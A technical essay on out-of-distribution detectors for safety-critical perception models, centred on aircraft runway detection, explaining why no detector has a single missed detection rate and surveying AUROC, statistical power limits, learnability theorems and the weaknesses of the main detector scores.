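# Why out-of-distribution detectors have no single missed detection rate, and what a safety assessment can use instead

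## What a missed detection rate measures

Developers train a machine learning model on examples and test it on more examples of the same kind, so good test results are weak evidence of how it will perform on other kinds of input. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. An OOD detector monitors a model's inputs in service and raises an alarm when one looks unlike the training data, so that a pilot or simpler software can stop relying on the model's output.

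A detector raises a false alarm when it flags a normal input, and it misses a detection when it fails to flag an abnormal one. Anyone with enough normal data can measure the false alarm rate, but the missed detection rate has no value until someone decides which abnormal inputs to count.

### From image to alarm

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a landing system for small aircraft that the Swiss company Daedalean built and flew in Florida. A forward-facing camera takes six images a second. One neural network finds the runway in each image, and software cuts out a square around it and scales it to 128 by 128 pixels. A second network, the runway extractor, estimates six geometrical quantities from this crop, such as the position of the vanishing point. Ordinary software then uses these quantities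 and the runway's width, taken from a database, to compute where the aircraft is relative to the runway.

An OOD detector runs alongside the extractor. The engineers trained four copies of the extractor from different random starting weights, and each copy produces an estimate of the six quantities and a variance that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. The four estimates should lie close together on a familiar crop and tend to spread on an unfamiliar one. The software adds the spread between the copies to the average of their variances, divides by the values typical of the training data, and reduces the result to a single number, the score s(x) of the input x. If s(x) exceeds a fixed threshold t, the detector raises an alarm, and the extractor's output for that frame has no performance guarantee.

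Every detector has a function that scores each input and a threshold that determines which scores raise an alarm. The score can be much cruder. For the same task, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how irregular the pixel values are) and amount of edges in each image. Their detector raises an alarm if any of the four falls in a range that was rare among the training images.

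### The two error rates

Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q some other distribution, say that of runway images in fog. Then:

- false alarm rate = P(s(x) > t), the probability of an alarm when x comes from P;
- missed detection rate = Q(s(x) ≤ t), the probability of no alarm when x comes from Q.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by Daedalean and the European aviation regulator, treats a detector as a statistical test. The test gives evidence for or against the hypothesis that an input comes from the expected distribution, but not a definitive answer.

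At a given threshold t, the false alarm rate does not depend on Q. A team can run the detector on held-out normal images, count the alarms, and choose t accordingly before collecting any abnormal images. Balduzzi and colleagues set their threshold at 0.66 times the 99th percentile of the training scores. At that threshold, the detector accepted 96.4% of normal crops, a false alarm rate of 3.6%. At six frames a second, this would be about 13 false alarms a minute if the test crops were typical of flight. At 1.06 times the percentile, the false alarm rate drops to 0.9%.

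The higher threshold also causes more missed detections, and to measure these the team had to choose a Q. They used runway-free crops that the first network had wrongly marked as runways during flight. They reported that precision, the share of accepted crops that did contain a runway, fell from 98.6% at the lower threshold to 87.6% at the higher one. Precision depends on how many normal and abnormal crops the test set contains, so it does not give the missed detection rate by itself. The two precision figures do imply, however, that the higher threshold let through about ten times as many runway-free crops as the lower one. It raised a quarter as many false alarms. These results cover only runway-free crops, so they are no evidence about a fogged lens. Balduzzi and colleagues list images with aberrations and approaches in unsuitable environments as further cases that an OOD test set should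 represent.

### Why AUROC is a different quantity

Research papers on detectors usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as their main metric. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves through all its possible values. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more abnormal than a random normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found that every paper they reviewed reported AUROC.

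AUROC still depends on Q, and it also averages over thresholds. Write M(a) for the missed detection rate when the threshold gives a false alarm rate of a. Then

1 − AUROC = ∫₀¹ M(a) da,

which is the missed detection rate averaged over every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each. Nobody would fly with a detector that raises an alarm on 60% of normal frames, yet its performance at that setting counts for as much as its performance at 1%. A deployed detector has one threshold and therefore one value of a.

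The difference can be large. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, an older detector, on a classifier for small photographs of animals and vehicles, with the threshold fixed at 5% false alarms. On photographs of other objects, ODIN had an AUROC of 99.1% and missed 4.3%. On pictures of house numbers, its AUROC was 89.9%, which corresponds to an average missed detection rate of about 10%, but it missed 50.9% at the fixed threshold.

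The missed detection rate M(a) never increases as the false alarm rate a rises, so it is at most (1 − AUROC)/a. This bound is loose at the low false alarm rates that matter. With an AUROC of 0.99, a detector could miss up to 20% of out-of-distribution inputs at a 5% false alarm rate, and at 1% it could miss every out-of-distribution input.

The same gap appears when one holds the missed detection rate fixed and counts false alarms. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) covers detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. At thresholds that caught 90% of abnormal frames, the median detector gave 26,406 false alarms an hour, even on the dataset used to calibrate it. At ten frames a second, that is a false alarm on roughly 73% of all frames.

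AUROC is better for ranking detectors against each other. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, found that for eight of nine injected anomalies, the detector with the best AUROC also had the fewest false alarms at a fixed detection rate.

Many papers also report a "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", measured at one threshold. This label has two opposite meanings, depending on which class is called positive. In *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, normal inputs are the positive class, so the figure is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of normal ones. That is a missed detection rate at 5% false alarms. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, anomalies are the positive class, so the figure is a false alarm rate at 5% missed detections. Humblot-Renaux and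 colleagues found both conventions in the literature, along with papers that never state which one they use.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A safety engineer worries more about wrong guidance than about unfamiliar images, and either can occur without the other. Thin fog may visibly change an image but leave the runway easy to locate, so the input is OOD but the output is right. The network may also misplace the runway in a clear image like those it trained on.

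Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how many of a classifier's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They could simulate one because they knew which test images came from the normal dataset. The detector did best when the abnormal images showed objects outside the classifier's categories, which the classifier always gets wrong. Even then, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in the median experiment, and all the missed errors were on normal images. It did worse when the abnormal images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

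Errors therefore need a separate rate, the missed error rate, which is the probability that the detector raises no alarm given that the monitored model's output is wrong. Dario and colleagues tested their detector on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were absent from training, and on copies with artificial fog. They counted an output as wrong if it missed the runway, marked one that wasn't there, or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was below 70% of their combined area. The last three rows below are calculated from their figures.

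| Share of images | Unmodified | Light fog | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output wrong, alarm | 4.1% | 8.9% | 28.1% |
| Output wrong, no alarm | 16.1% | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Output right, alarm | 15.0% | 31.1% | 66.6% |
| Output right, no alarm | 64.8% | 44.7% | 4.1% |
| **False alarm rate** | 19.1% | | |
| **Missed detection rate** | | 60.0% | 5.3% |
| **Missed error rate** | 79.7% | 63.2% | 4.1% |

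In heavy fog the detector looks excellent by either measure of misses, but on two thirds of the images it raised an alarm when the network had located the runway correctly. On the unmodified images it missed four in five of the network's errors. (The 19.1% is only approximately a false alarm rate, because the unmodified set includes some views from outside the intended approach path.) The missed error rate has one clear advantage, which Guérin and colleagues stress. Anyone who knows the true answer can tell whether an output is wrong, but deciding whether a somewhat brightened photograph counts as OOD takes judgment. In their example, a brightness factor of 2 lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, and it is hard to say whether such images are OOD. But the missed error rate also depends on the choice of images, as the bottom row of the table shows.

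The scores cause some of the confusion between the two questions. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors built on a model's uncertainty conflate "uncertain" with "out of distribution", and that detectors built on its internal features similarly conflate "far from the training data" with "out of distribution". Daedalean's score is based on uncertainty, and Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag an image that is merely difficult. All the false alarms they show are images of runways that are very far away, very close or hard to see.

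### The design domain and the kinds of abnormal input

A learned component's operational design domain is the set of operating conditions for which engineers design it. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses the term this way in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) and gives environment, geography and time of day as examples. The domain for Dario and colleagues' runway detector requires the aircraft to be inside a cone from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles before the runway. The runway must be fully visible and have distinctive markings, and the conditions must be clear daylight without fog or rain.

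This domain is a specification, and the training data may not cover all of it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic sign recognizer designed for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the recognizer may never have learned it because too few training images contain it. Checking the domain at runtime also differs from OOD detection. Dario and colleagues check the landing cone using position and attitude data, which fog does not change, so this check would not detect fog.

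A runway-detection model can receive several kinds of abnormal input. In a near shift, the inputs closely resemble the training data but differ in some respect, such as showing a runway in a desert when no training image does. In a far shift, the inputs are clearly unlike the training data, such as a crop that contains a car park and no runway. An adversarial input is chosen to make the model, the out-of-distribution detector or both fail, often through changes too small for a person to notice. A sensor fault comes from the equipment, such as a camera that has lost focus or vibrates because its mounting is worn. These categories overlap, since a slightly defocused camera produces images that are also a near shift.

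A safety engineer would like one missed detection rate for all abnormal inputs, because it could be used to calculate how often they go undetected. If abnormal inputs occur at a rate λ and the detector misses a fraction m of them, undetected abnormal inputs occur at the rate λ × m, which the engineer can compare with the tolerable rate for the aircraft. Cima and colleagues hold that an OOD detector is subject to statistical analysis similar to that of the function it guards, so it is reasonable to ask for an estimate of m. However, the product is meaningful only if λ and m refer to the same inputs. Multiplying the frequency of fog by an m measured on runway-free crops does not give the rate of undetected fog. A single m for all abnormal inputs would require a Q that represents everything unusual the camera might deliver, in the right proportions.

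## Why no detector has a single missed detection rate

By definition, an OOD input can come from any distribution Q other than the training distribution P. For any practical detector, one can therefore choose a Q whose inputs it always misses, another whose inputs it always catches, and others that give every missed detection rate in between.

### Constructing a shift that a detector misses

If Q produces only abnormal inputs that a detector accepts, the detector's missed detection rate is 1. Such a Q exists for any detector that accepts at least one abnormal input. Practical detectors accept plenty of them, because they have to accept nearly all normal inputs, including many that were not in the training data.

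At its lower threshold, Balduzzi and colleagues' detector accepted some runway-free crops, which are abnormal inputs, and flagged the others. If Q draws a share w of its crops from the accepted group and the rest from the flagged group, the missed detection rate is w. Since w can be any number from 0 to 1, every number in that range is the correct missed detection rate for some Q, even though the detector, the threshold and the kind of abnormal input stay the same.

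An assessor can sometimes find a detector's blind spot from its design alone. Dario and colleagues' detector measures four quantities, such as brightness. If the software computes them over the whole image, turning the image upside down changes none of them, so the detector would accept upside-down runways as often as upright ones.

Cima and colleagues describe a general reason why detectors miss some changes. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 dimensions, too many for most statistical methods, so engineers first map each image to a smaller set of features. If the features have the wrong distribution, the images must too, but images with the wrong distribution can still produce features with the right one. A change that doesn't alter the features can't alter the detector's score, so no threshold will detect it.

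*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou et al., 2025) gives a formal version of the worst case, called a no-free-lunch theorem. For any detector and any fixed P, there is a Q on which the detector does no better than random guessing. The proof assumes that half of all inputs are normal and half abnormal. A detector with false alarm rate a and missed detection rate m then misjudges (a + m)/2 of the inputs. If it is no more likely to raise an alarm on inputs from Q than on normal inputs, then m is at least 1 − a, and it misjudges at least half of all inputs. Upside-down runways are an example of such a Q.

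The theorem is slightly weaker than the construction above. For a detector with a 1% false alarm rate, it guarantees a Q with a missed detection rate of at least 99%, whereas the construction gives 100%. The theorem also doesn't require Q to be a shift that matters, since the proof works with Q equal to P.

Seleznova and colleagues avoid the problem by defining an input as OOD only if it lies outside the support of P, roughly the set of inputs that P can produce. An ideal detector would flag everything outside the support and nothing inside it, so it would have the same missed detection rate, 0, for every Q that stays outside. However, if a camera freezes on one good frame, all its inputs come from inside the support, and this definition doesn't count any of them as abnormal.

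The support is also unknown, so a detector has to estimate it. The same paper proves that an input is outside the support if the internal features a network computes for it meet a certain condition. An input that does not meet the condition could be inside or outside the support, so this guarantee can rule out false alarms but puts no limit on missed detections.

### How many kinds of change one detector can cover

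These constructions choose Q after looking at the detector. Statistical theory also limits a designer's ability to build a detector that catches most changes of a given size, whatever their form.

The missed detection rate depends on Q even when each input is a single number. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses an example in which normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The detector raises an alarm when an input is more than 1.96 from zero, so its false alarm rate is 5%. If the mean moves to 4, a short calculation shows that the detector misses 2% of inputs. It misses 48% if the mean moves to 2, and 83% if it moves to 1. If the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation halves, it misses 99.99%, because the shifted inputs tend to be closer to zero than normal inputs are.

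An image contains many numbers, which can change in many combinations. Statisticians study this situation as goodness-of-fit testing, in which a test must determine whether data came from a stated distribution without a specified alternative. A test's power against an alternative is the probability that it raises an alarm when that alternative is true, or one minus the missed detection rate. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that every such test has appreciable power in only a limited number of independent directions away from the stated distribution.

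The result concerns a Gaussian shift model. In a simple version, a normal input is a list of independent measurements, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a shift adds a fixed amount to each measurement. These amounts form a vector whose length is the size of the shift and whose orientation is its direction. Two directions are orthogonal if they are at right angles, as when one shift changes only the first measurement and another changes only the second.

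Take any set of orthogonal directions and any detector with false alarm rate a. Let gᵢ be the largest difference between a and the probability of an alarm, over all shifts in direction i of size up to K. Janssen's Lemma 2.1 is then

Σᵢ gᵢ² ≤ a(1 − a)(exp(K²) − 1).

The right-hand side is a fixed budget. It does not grow with the number of directions, and no detector design can increase it.

The proof uses the fact that one quantity cannot correlate strongly with many independent ones, because its squared correlations with them sum to at most 1. Here the one quantity is the alarm, which on normal inputs equals 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise, so its variance is at most a(1 − a). The independent quantities are the likelihood ratios, one for each orthogonal direction. Each ratio is how many times more probable an input is under the shift in that direction than under normal conditions, and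 its variance on normal inputs is exp(K²) − 1 for a shift of size K. The gain in direction i equals the covariance between the alarm and that direction's likelihood ratio, so substituting the two variances into the bound on squared correlations gives the lemma.

Suppose a = 0.001 and K = 3. No detector can then reach 90% power in even one direction, because the best detector for a single known shift of size 3 has only 46% power at this false alarm rate. The lemma gives a weaker limit. The budget is 0.000999 × 8,102, or about 8.1, and 90% power in one direction is a gain of 0.899, which uses 0.81 of that 8.1, so the lemma allows at most ten such directions. At 40% power, it allows at most 50. If the designer accepts a false alarm rate of 5%, the budget rises to 385, and at most 532 directions can have 90% power.

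A space of 786,432 dimensions has 786,432 orthogonal directions. If a shift of size 3 is possible along every one of them, the lemma also sets a lower limit on the missed detection rate averaged over all the directions. That limit is 99.5% with a = 0.001 and about 93% with a = 0.05.

These figures depend on the assumptions, and they overstate the difficulty for real images in several ways:

- **Size.** The budget grows extremely fast with K. At a false alarm rate of 0.001, no detector reaches 90% power in any direction until K is about 4.4, and from about 4.5 the lemma no longer rules out 90% power in all 786,432 directions. It restricts the detection of faint shifts only.
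- **Number of observations.** The calculation is for a detector that judges one image at a time. Janssen shows that n independent observations of the same shift increase its effective size by a factor of √n, so nine of them turn a shift of size 1 into one of size 3. Fog persists through an approach, and a detector that pools frames could benefit, though less than this suggests because successive frames are nearly identical.
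- **Distribution.** Pixels are not independent Gaussian measurements. Cima and colleagues point out that realistic images fill only a small part of the full space, a part that is hard to describe. Changing an image in a way that normal images almost never vary can be a very large shift in Janssen's sense, even if few people would notice it. Without the Gaussian model, the same argument works for any set of shifts whose likelihood ratios are uncorrelated, with their actual variance in place of exp(K²) − 1.

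For larger shifts, the lemma does not rule out a detector that performs well in every one of a set of orthogonal directions, but such a detector can still miss shifts in other directions. For example, a detector that raises an alarm when any one of 786,432 independent measurements is more than 6.07 standard deviations from its mean has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It catches 90% of shifts of size 7.4 that fall entirely on one measurement, whichever one that is. If a shift of the same size is spread evenly over all the measurements, each moves by less than 0.01 standard deviations, and the detector misses 99.9% of such shifts. A detector that adds up all the measurements catches nearly every evenly spread shift of this size but misses 99.9% of those that fall on one measurement.

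Standard statistical tests are also more sensitive to some changes than others. According to Janssen, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is, roughly speaking, most sensitive to changes in the median. *On the statistical analysis of grouped data* (2024) identifies a family of small deviations that Pearson's chi-squared test detects no more often than it raises false alarms, in the large-sample limit. *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials* (2017) compared six tests in simulations with 400 observations spread over 1,000 categories. One test, based on squared differences, did well when the change affected few categories and poorly when it affected many. Two tests designed for this setting were much more robust across the simulated cases, so careful design helps.

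Statisticians generally accept all of this. *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016) calls it well known that any goodness-of-fit test has poor power against small deviations, except possibly in finitely many directions. *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (2012) similarly argues that checks on regression models have little power unless the analyst can define the alternatives narrowly. Janssen advises finding out which changes a test detects best and choosing a test that suits the application, which still requires someone to decide which changes matter.

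### What a detector can learn from normal data

Janssen's analysis assumes P is known, but a real detector has to learn it from examples. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when this is possible if all the examples are normal. They consider a family of pairs (P, Q) and measure a detector by its risk, essentially its error rate on a mixture of inputs from P and Q. Detection is learnable for the family if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable risk as the number of training examples grows, at a rate that holds for every pair.

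If the family contains all pairs of P and Q, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all candidate detectors are equivalent. This is because P and Q can overlap. For example, some images could come from either a clear day or a day with very faint haze. Whether flagging them reduces the total error depends on how common haze is, and normal examples contain no information about that.

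Detection can remain unlearnable even when P and Q don't overlap. Fang and colleagues studied the family of all pairs in which P and Q have disjoint supports, and proved that under mild conditions detection is not learnable if the detectors come from a class with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension measures a class's flexibility by the size of the largest set of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, which is enough to guarantee learnability in ordinary classification. The paper proves similar results for AUROC, so switching to that metric doesn't avoid the problem.

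Fang and colleagues showed that when normal and abnormal inputs have disjoint supports, meaning they never overlap, sufficiently large neural networks can learn detection exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition. With 256 levels for each colour value, a 512 by 512 image can take 256^786,432 forms, a number with about 1.9 million digits. But the guarantee has little practical value at that scale. With disjoint supports, a detector that accepts only images in its training data never misses an abnormal one. But if normal operation can produce N equally likely images, this detector needs about 3N training images to reach a 5% false alarm rate.

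In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, which lets the algorithm keep collecting training examples until it has enough for the given P, whereas uniform learnability requires the desired accuracy to determine the number in advance. They show that disjoint supports do not guarantee learnability even by this weaker standard and with no restriction on the class of detectors, which disproves an earlier conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

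The proof uses cases in which the right detector accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. Abnormal inputs always equal the excluded number, and normal examples do not reveal which number that is. An algorithm can only be sure of catching abnormal inputs by flagging much of the interval, which causes false alarms. If a share α of inputs is abnormal, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every case where normal and abnormal inputs never overlap. When half the inputs are abnormal, this limit is 25%.

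The result changes if every abnormal input is more than a known distance τ from every normal one. A detector can then accept an input if it lies within τ of some training example and flag it otherwise. No abnormal input can be that close, so the missed detection rate is exactly 0 for every Q that satisfies the assumption, even with a single training example. Additional examples only reduce the false alarm rate. Choosing the number of examples in advance also requires a bound on how far apart normal inputs can be, so that a finite number of balls of radius τ covers them all. The number of balls grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Dividing each of 100 axes in two already produces about 10³⁰ cells.

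Garov and Chaudhuri summarise their results in a table of conditions, given here in plainer terms.

| What one assumes about normal and abnormal inputs | Learnable if the number of examples is left open? | Learnable if it must be fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between the supports | Yes | Yes, if the normal data are bounded |
| Disjoint supports, and a known limit on how abruptly the density of P or of Q can change | Yes | Yes, if the normal data are bounded |
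| Disjoint supports, and a convex normal region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and P has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even if the normal data are bounded |

The limit on abrupt changes has much the same effect as a minimum distance between normal and abnormal inputs. If the density of Q is zero at normal inputs and can only rise slowly away from them, few abnormal inputs can be very close to normal ones. If the limit applies to P instead, few normal inputs can be close to the abnormal region, and a detector can accept inputs where training examples are dense.

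If a region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, a detector can safely accept everything that lies between training examples. This fails if almost all normal inputs lie on the edge of the region. For example, a polygon that joins any number of points on a circle contains no other points on the circle. Requiring P to have a density rules this out, because the edge then has zero probability. But most of the probability can still lie very close to the edge, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every P.

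These conditions seem unlikely to hold for runway images. Fog can be arbitrarily thin, so foggy images can be arbitrarily close to clear ones, and a minimum distance exists only if the engineers count very thin fog as normal. The set of normal images is also not convex, because averaging two runway photographs produces a double exposure, which is not a normal image. Fang and colleagues make a similar distinction, showing that far shifts are learnable under suitable conditions but leaving open whether near shifts can be detected.

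Another approach is to assume something about the shape of the normal region. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from positive examples only, which is the same problem as OOD detection when the only labels are "normal" and "abnormal". The algorithm is given a class of candidate regions, one of which is the true normal region. One such algorithm accepts an input only if it belongs to every candidate region that contains all the training examples. Like the detector built from balls, this algorithm never accepts an abnormal input. It succeeds for every P if and only if the class of all finite intersections of candidate regions has finite VC dimension.

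Boxes satisfy this condition because the intersection of two boxes is a box. If the normal region is a box, with lower and upper limits on brightness, saturation and so on, a detector can learn it by accepting the ranges that occur in training. Half-planes are easy to learn from examples on both sides of the line, but they fail the condition because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, and the class of such polygons has no finite VC dimension. Ben-David and colleagues also show that a further condition applies if the algorithm has to output one of the candidate regions.

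The worst case has been known since at least 1987. Natarajan, who began a closely related line of work, remarked that year that if the distribution can be arbitrary, it is easy to force any learning algorithm to be wrong with a probability approaching 1.

A detector could get some of the missing information from the inputs it receives in service. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* proposes a detector that adjusts its decision boundary as new data arrive. Such a detector is no longer limited to normal examples, which weakens the assumption behind the impossibility results. But its missed detection rate depends on the inputs it has already received as well as on Q, and the first abnormal inputs arrive before it has had any to adapt to.

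### Why detectors work in practice

The theorems show that a bad Q exists, but they give no reason to think that it is likely, so they do not prove that OOD detection is useless. Real shifts, such as changes in weather, are not selected to exploit a detector's blind spots, and detectors often do well in tests. Heavy fog, for example, changes most of an image at once, and even the simple detector of Dario and colleagues rarely missed it. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and because the methods face something like average cases.

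However, this reply makes the figure depend on an assumption about which shifts occur. In the minimum-distance and box examples, that assumption alone sets the missed detection rate at zero, and the training data affect only the false alarm rate. If the assumption is wrong, collecting more normal data will not reveal the error. Similarly, a rate measured on a benchmark applies in service only if the abnormal inputs there resemble those in the benchmark. Measured rates differ enough between benchmarks for this condition to matter.

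An engineer can combine many missed detection rates into one by specifying a set of shifts and taking either the highest rate in the set or a weighted average. Both methods require knowing which shifts the set contains. No finite list, and no region that anyone can describe in advance, is known to include every shift a camera may encounter. The number of possible digital images is finite, but nobody can say which of them will occur or how often. Some engineering fields agree on a bounded list of faults, and a single rate is then meaningful relative to that list.

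Suppose that a team has listed several kinds of shift, that kind i makes up a share wᵢ of all abnormal inputs, and that the detector misses a fraction mᵢ of them. Let w₀ be the share that belongs to no listed kind. The overall missed detection rate m then satisfies

Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ ≤ m ≤ Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ + w₀.

If the detector misses 1% of every listed kind of abnormal input and 5% of abnormal inputs are unlisted, its overall missed detection rate m is between 0.95% and 5.95%. Testing more images of the listed kinds improves the estimates of the mᵢ but does not narrow this range, because its width is w₀, the share of abnormal inputs that are unlisted. Normal data provide no information about w₀, and if nothing else is known about it, m could be as high as 100%.

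## Near and far shifts

Even for a single listed kind of shift, the missed detection rate mᵢ depends heavily on how the detector computes its score, because different scores respond to different properties of an image.

### What the main scores measure

Most research on these scores uses image classifiers. Given an image x, a classifier first computes a long list of numbers, the features z(x), and then combines them into one number for each category c, the logit f_c(x). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

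p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

The simplest score is one minus the largest of these probabilities, so the detector raises an alarm when the classifier is unsure. The score rises for images that fall between known categories. It does not depend on the overall level of the logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 10, 2 and 1 give a softmax confidence of 99.95%, and so do logits of 4, −4 and −5.

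The energy score, −log Σ exp(f_c(x)), does depend on the overall level of the logits. It is about −10 in the first case and −4 in the second, so the second image scores as more abnormal. However, logits of 9.3, 9.3 and 1 also have an energy of about −10, even though the classifier gives two categories equal probability. The energy score cannot distinguish this image from one that the classifier assigns to a single category with high confidence.

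Softmax confidence can also be high very far from the training data, as Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa note when reviewing earlier work in *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Many networks are piecewise linear functions of their input. When an image's values are multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the logits of these networks eventually change at constant rates. The fastest-growing logit's lead over the others then keeps growing, and the confidence approaches 100%. Camera pixels have a maximum value, which limits this effect.

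The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead of the logits. Engineers compute the mean features μ_c of each category's training images, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. The score is the smallest value, over all categories, of

(z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c),

which is a squared distance that allows for the normal spread in each direction. Suppose that two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An image that is 2 above the mean on both has a distance of 2.1. An image that is 2 above on one and 2 below on the other has a distance of 8.9, because that combination is rare in training. The score therefore responds to unusual combinations of features.

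Some detectors combine features and logits. ViM (virtual-logit matching) measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data and compares this with the logits.

A generative model learns a probability density p(x) over whole images, without needing categories. The detector's score is −log p(x), so it raises an alarm when the likelihood is low.

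### Why a new object can score as a known one

A classifier is trained to separate its known categories, so its features need to preserve only the differences that help with this. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a model's internal representation cannot reveal a shift if the model is invariant to whatever the shift changes.

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a network that has learned to tell dogs from vehicles. The network may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles. A photograph of a cat could then produce nearly the same features as one of a dog, and therefore a high confidence, a low energy and a small Mahalanobis distance. Similarly, a runway network might respond to any long, pale strip with white markings, in which case all three scores could be about the same for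 a taxiway as for a runway.

Near semantic shifts like this are hard to study because images of new objects usually come from new sources, and a detector may respond to the photographic style instead of the object. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. Their normal images came from the standard version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They took images of new objects from the larger collection it comes from, which was gathered in the same way, and spent 20 hours choosing categories that people can tell apart from the known ones. They excluded violas, for example, because people confuse them with violins. Their final set had 31,807 images in 637 new categories.

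Across 13 networks, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 79.8% when the photographs of new objects came from the same source as those of known objects, and the best of the eight other detectors reached only 80.7%. On an older test set, whose photographs of new objects came from a different source, the best detector reached 90.1%, against 84.6% for softmax confidence. Much of the newer detectors' apparent advantage therefore disappeared when the photographs shared a source.

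The same detectors responded strongly to covariate shift. When Yang and colleagues compared photographs of new objects with sketches of known ones, ViM scored the sketch as more abnormal in 68% of pairs. They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier still recognised with 98% confidence. ViM rated the original photograph more normal than 99% of the new-object images, but the zoomed version more normal than only 62%.

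A runway monitor may benefit from some of this sensitivity, because changes in appearance such as fog can make the guidance wrong. The sensitivity is less useful for detecting a taxiway in clear weather, where only the content of the image is abnormal.

### Why a very different image can score as normal

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that generative models can fail on shifts that any person would call far, even though learning what whole images look like would seem to avoid the problem with features.

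"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports a test of Glow, a model that computes the density exactly. Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested on pictures of house numbers. The paper reports likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was higher by about 3,300 bits on average. A detector that flags low likelihoods would raise fewer alarms on the house numbers than on new CIFAR-10 photographs.

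Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect in two other types of generative model and in several other pairs of datasets. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to the clothing. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. In the reverse case, however, a model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher likelihood.

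Their explanation is that the house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less. If P and Q have the same mean, a second-order approximation around it gives

E_Q[log p(x)] − E_P[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr(H(Σ_Q − Σ_P)),

where E_P and E_Q are averages over P and Q, Σ_P and Σ_Q are their covariance matrices, H contains the second derivatives of log p at the mean, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the log density curves downwards from the mean, lower variance in Q makes the right-hand side positive. In a simplified version of Glow, this approximation favours the house numbers for almost any values of the model's parameters. The single-number Gaussian example in the previous section behaved in the same way when its standard deviation halved.

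The centre of a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions has a density e^1,536 times that of a typical sample, yet samples almost never fall near it. Images of a single colour behave somewhat like this central point, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that they had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Reducing an image's contrast by moving its pixels towards grey also raised its likelihood. Fog reduces contrast too, so a detector that relies on likelihood might well score a foggy runway as more normal than a clear one.

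One remedy is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. This would catch many of the house numbers, but as Jaziri and colleagues note, it still reduces the image to a single number. The detector would still miss an abnormal image with a typical likelihood.

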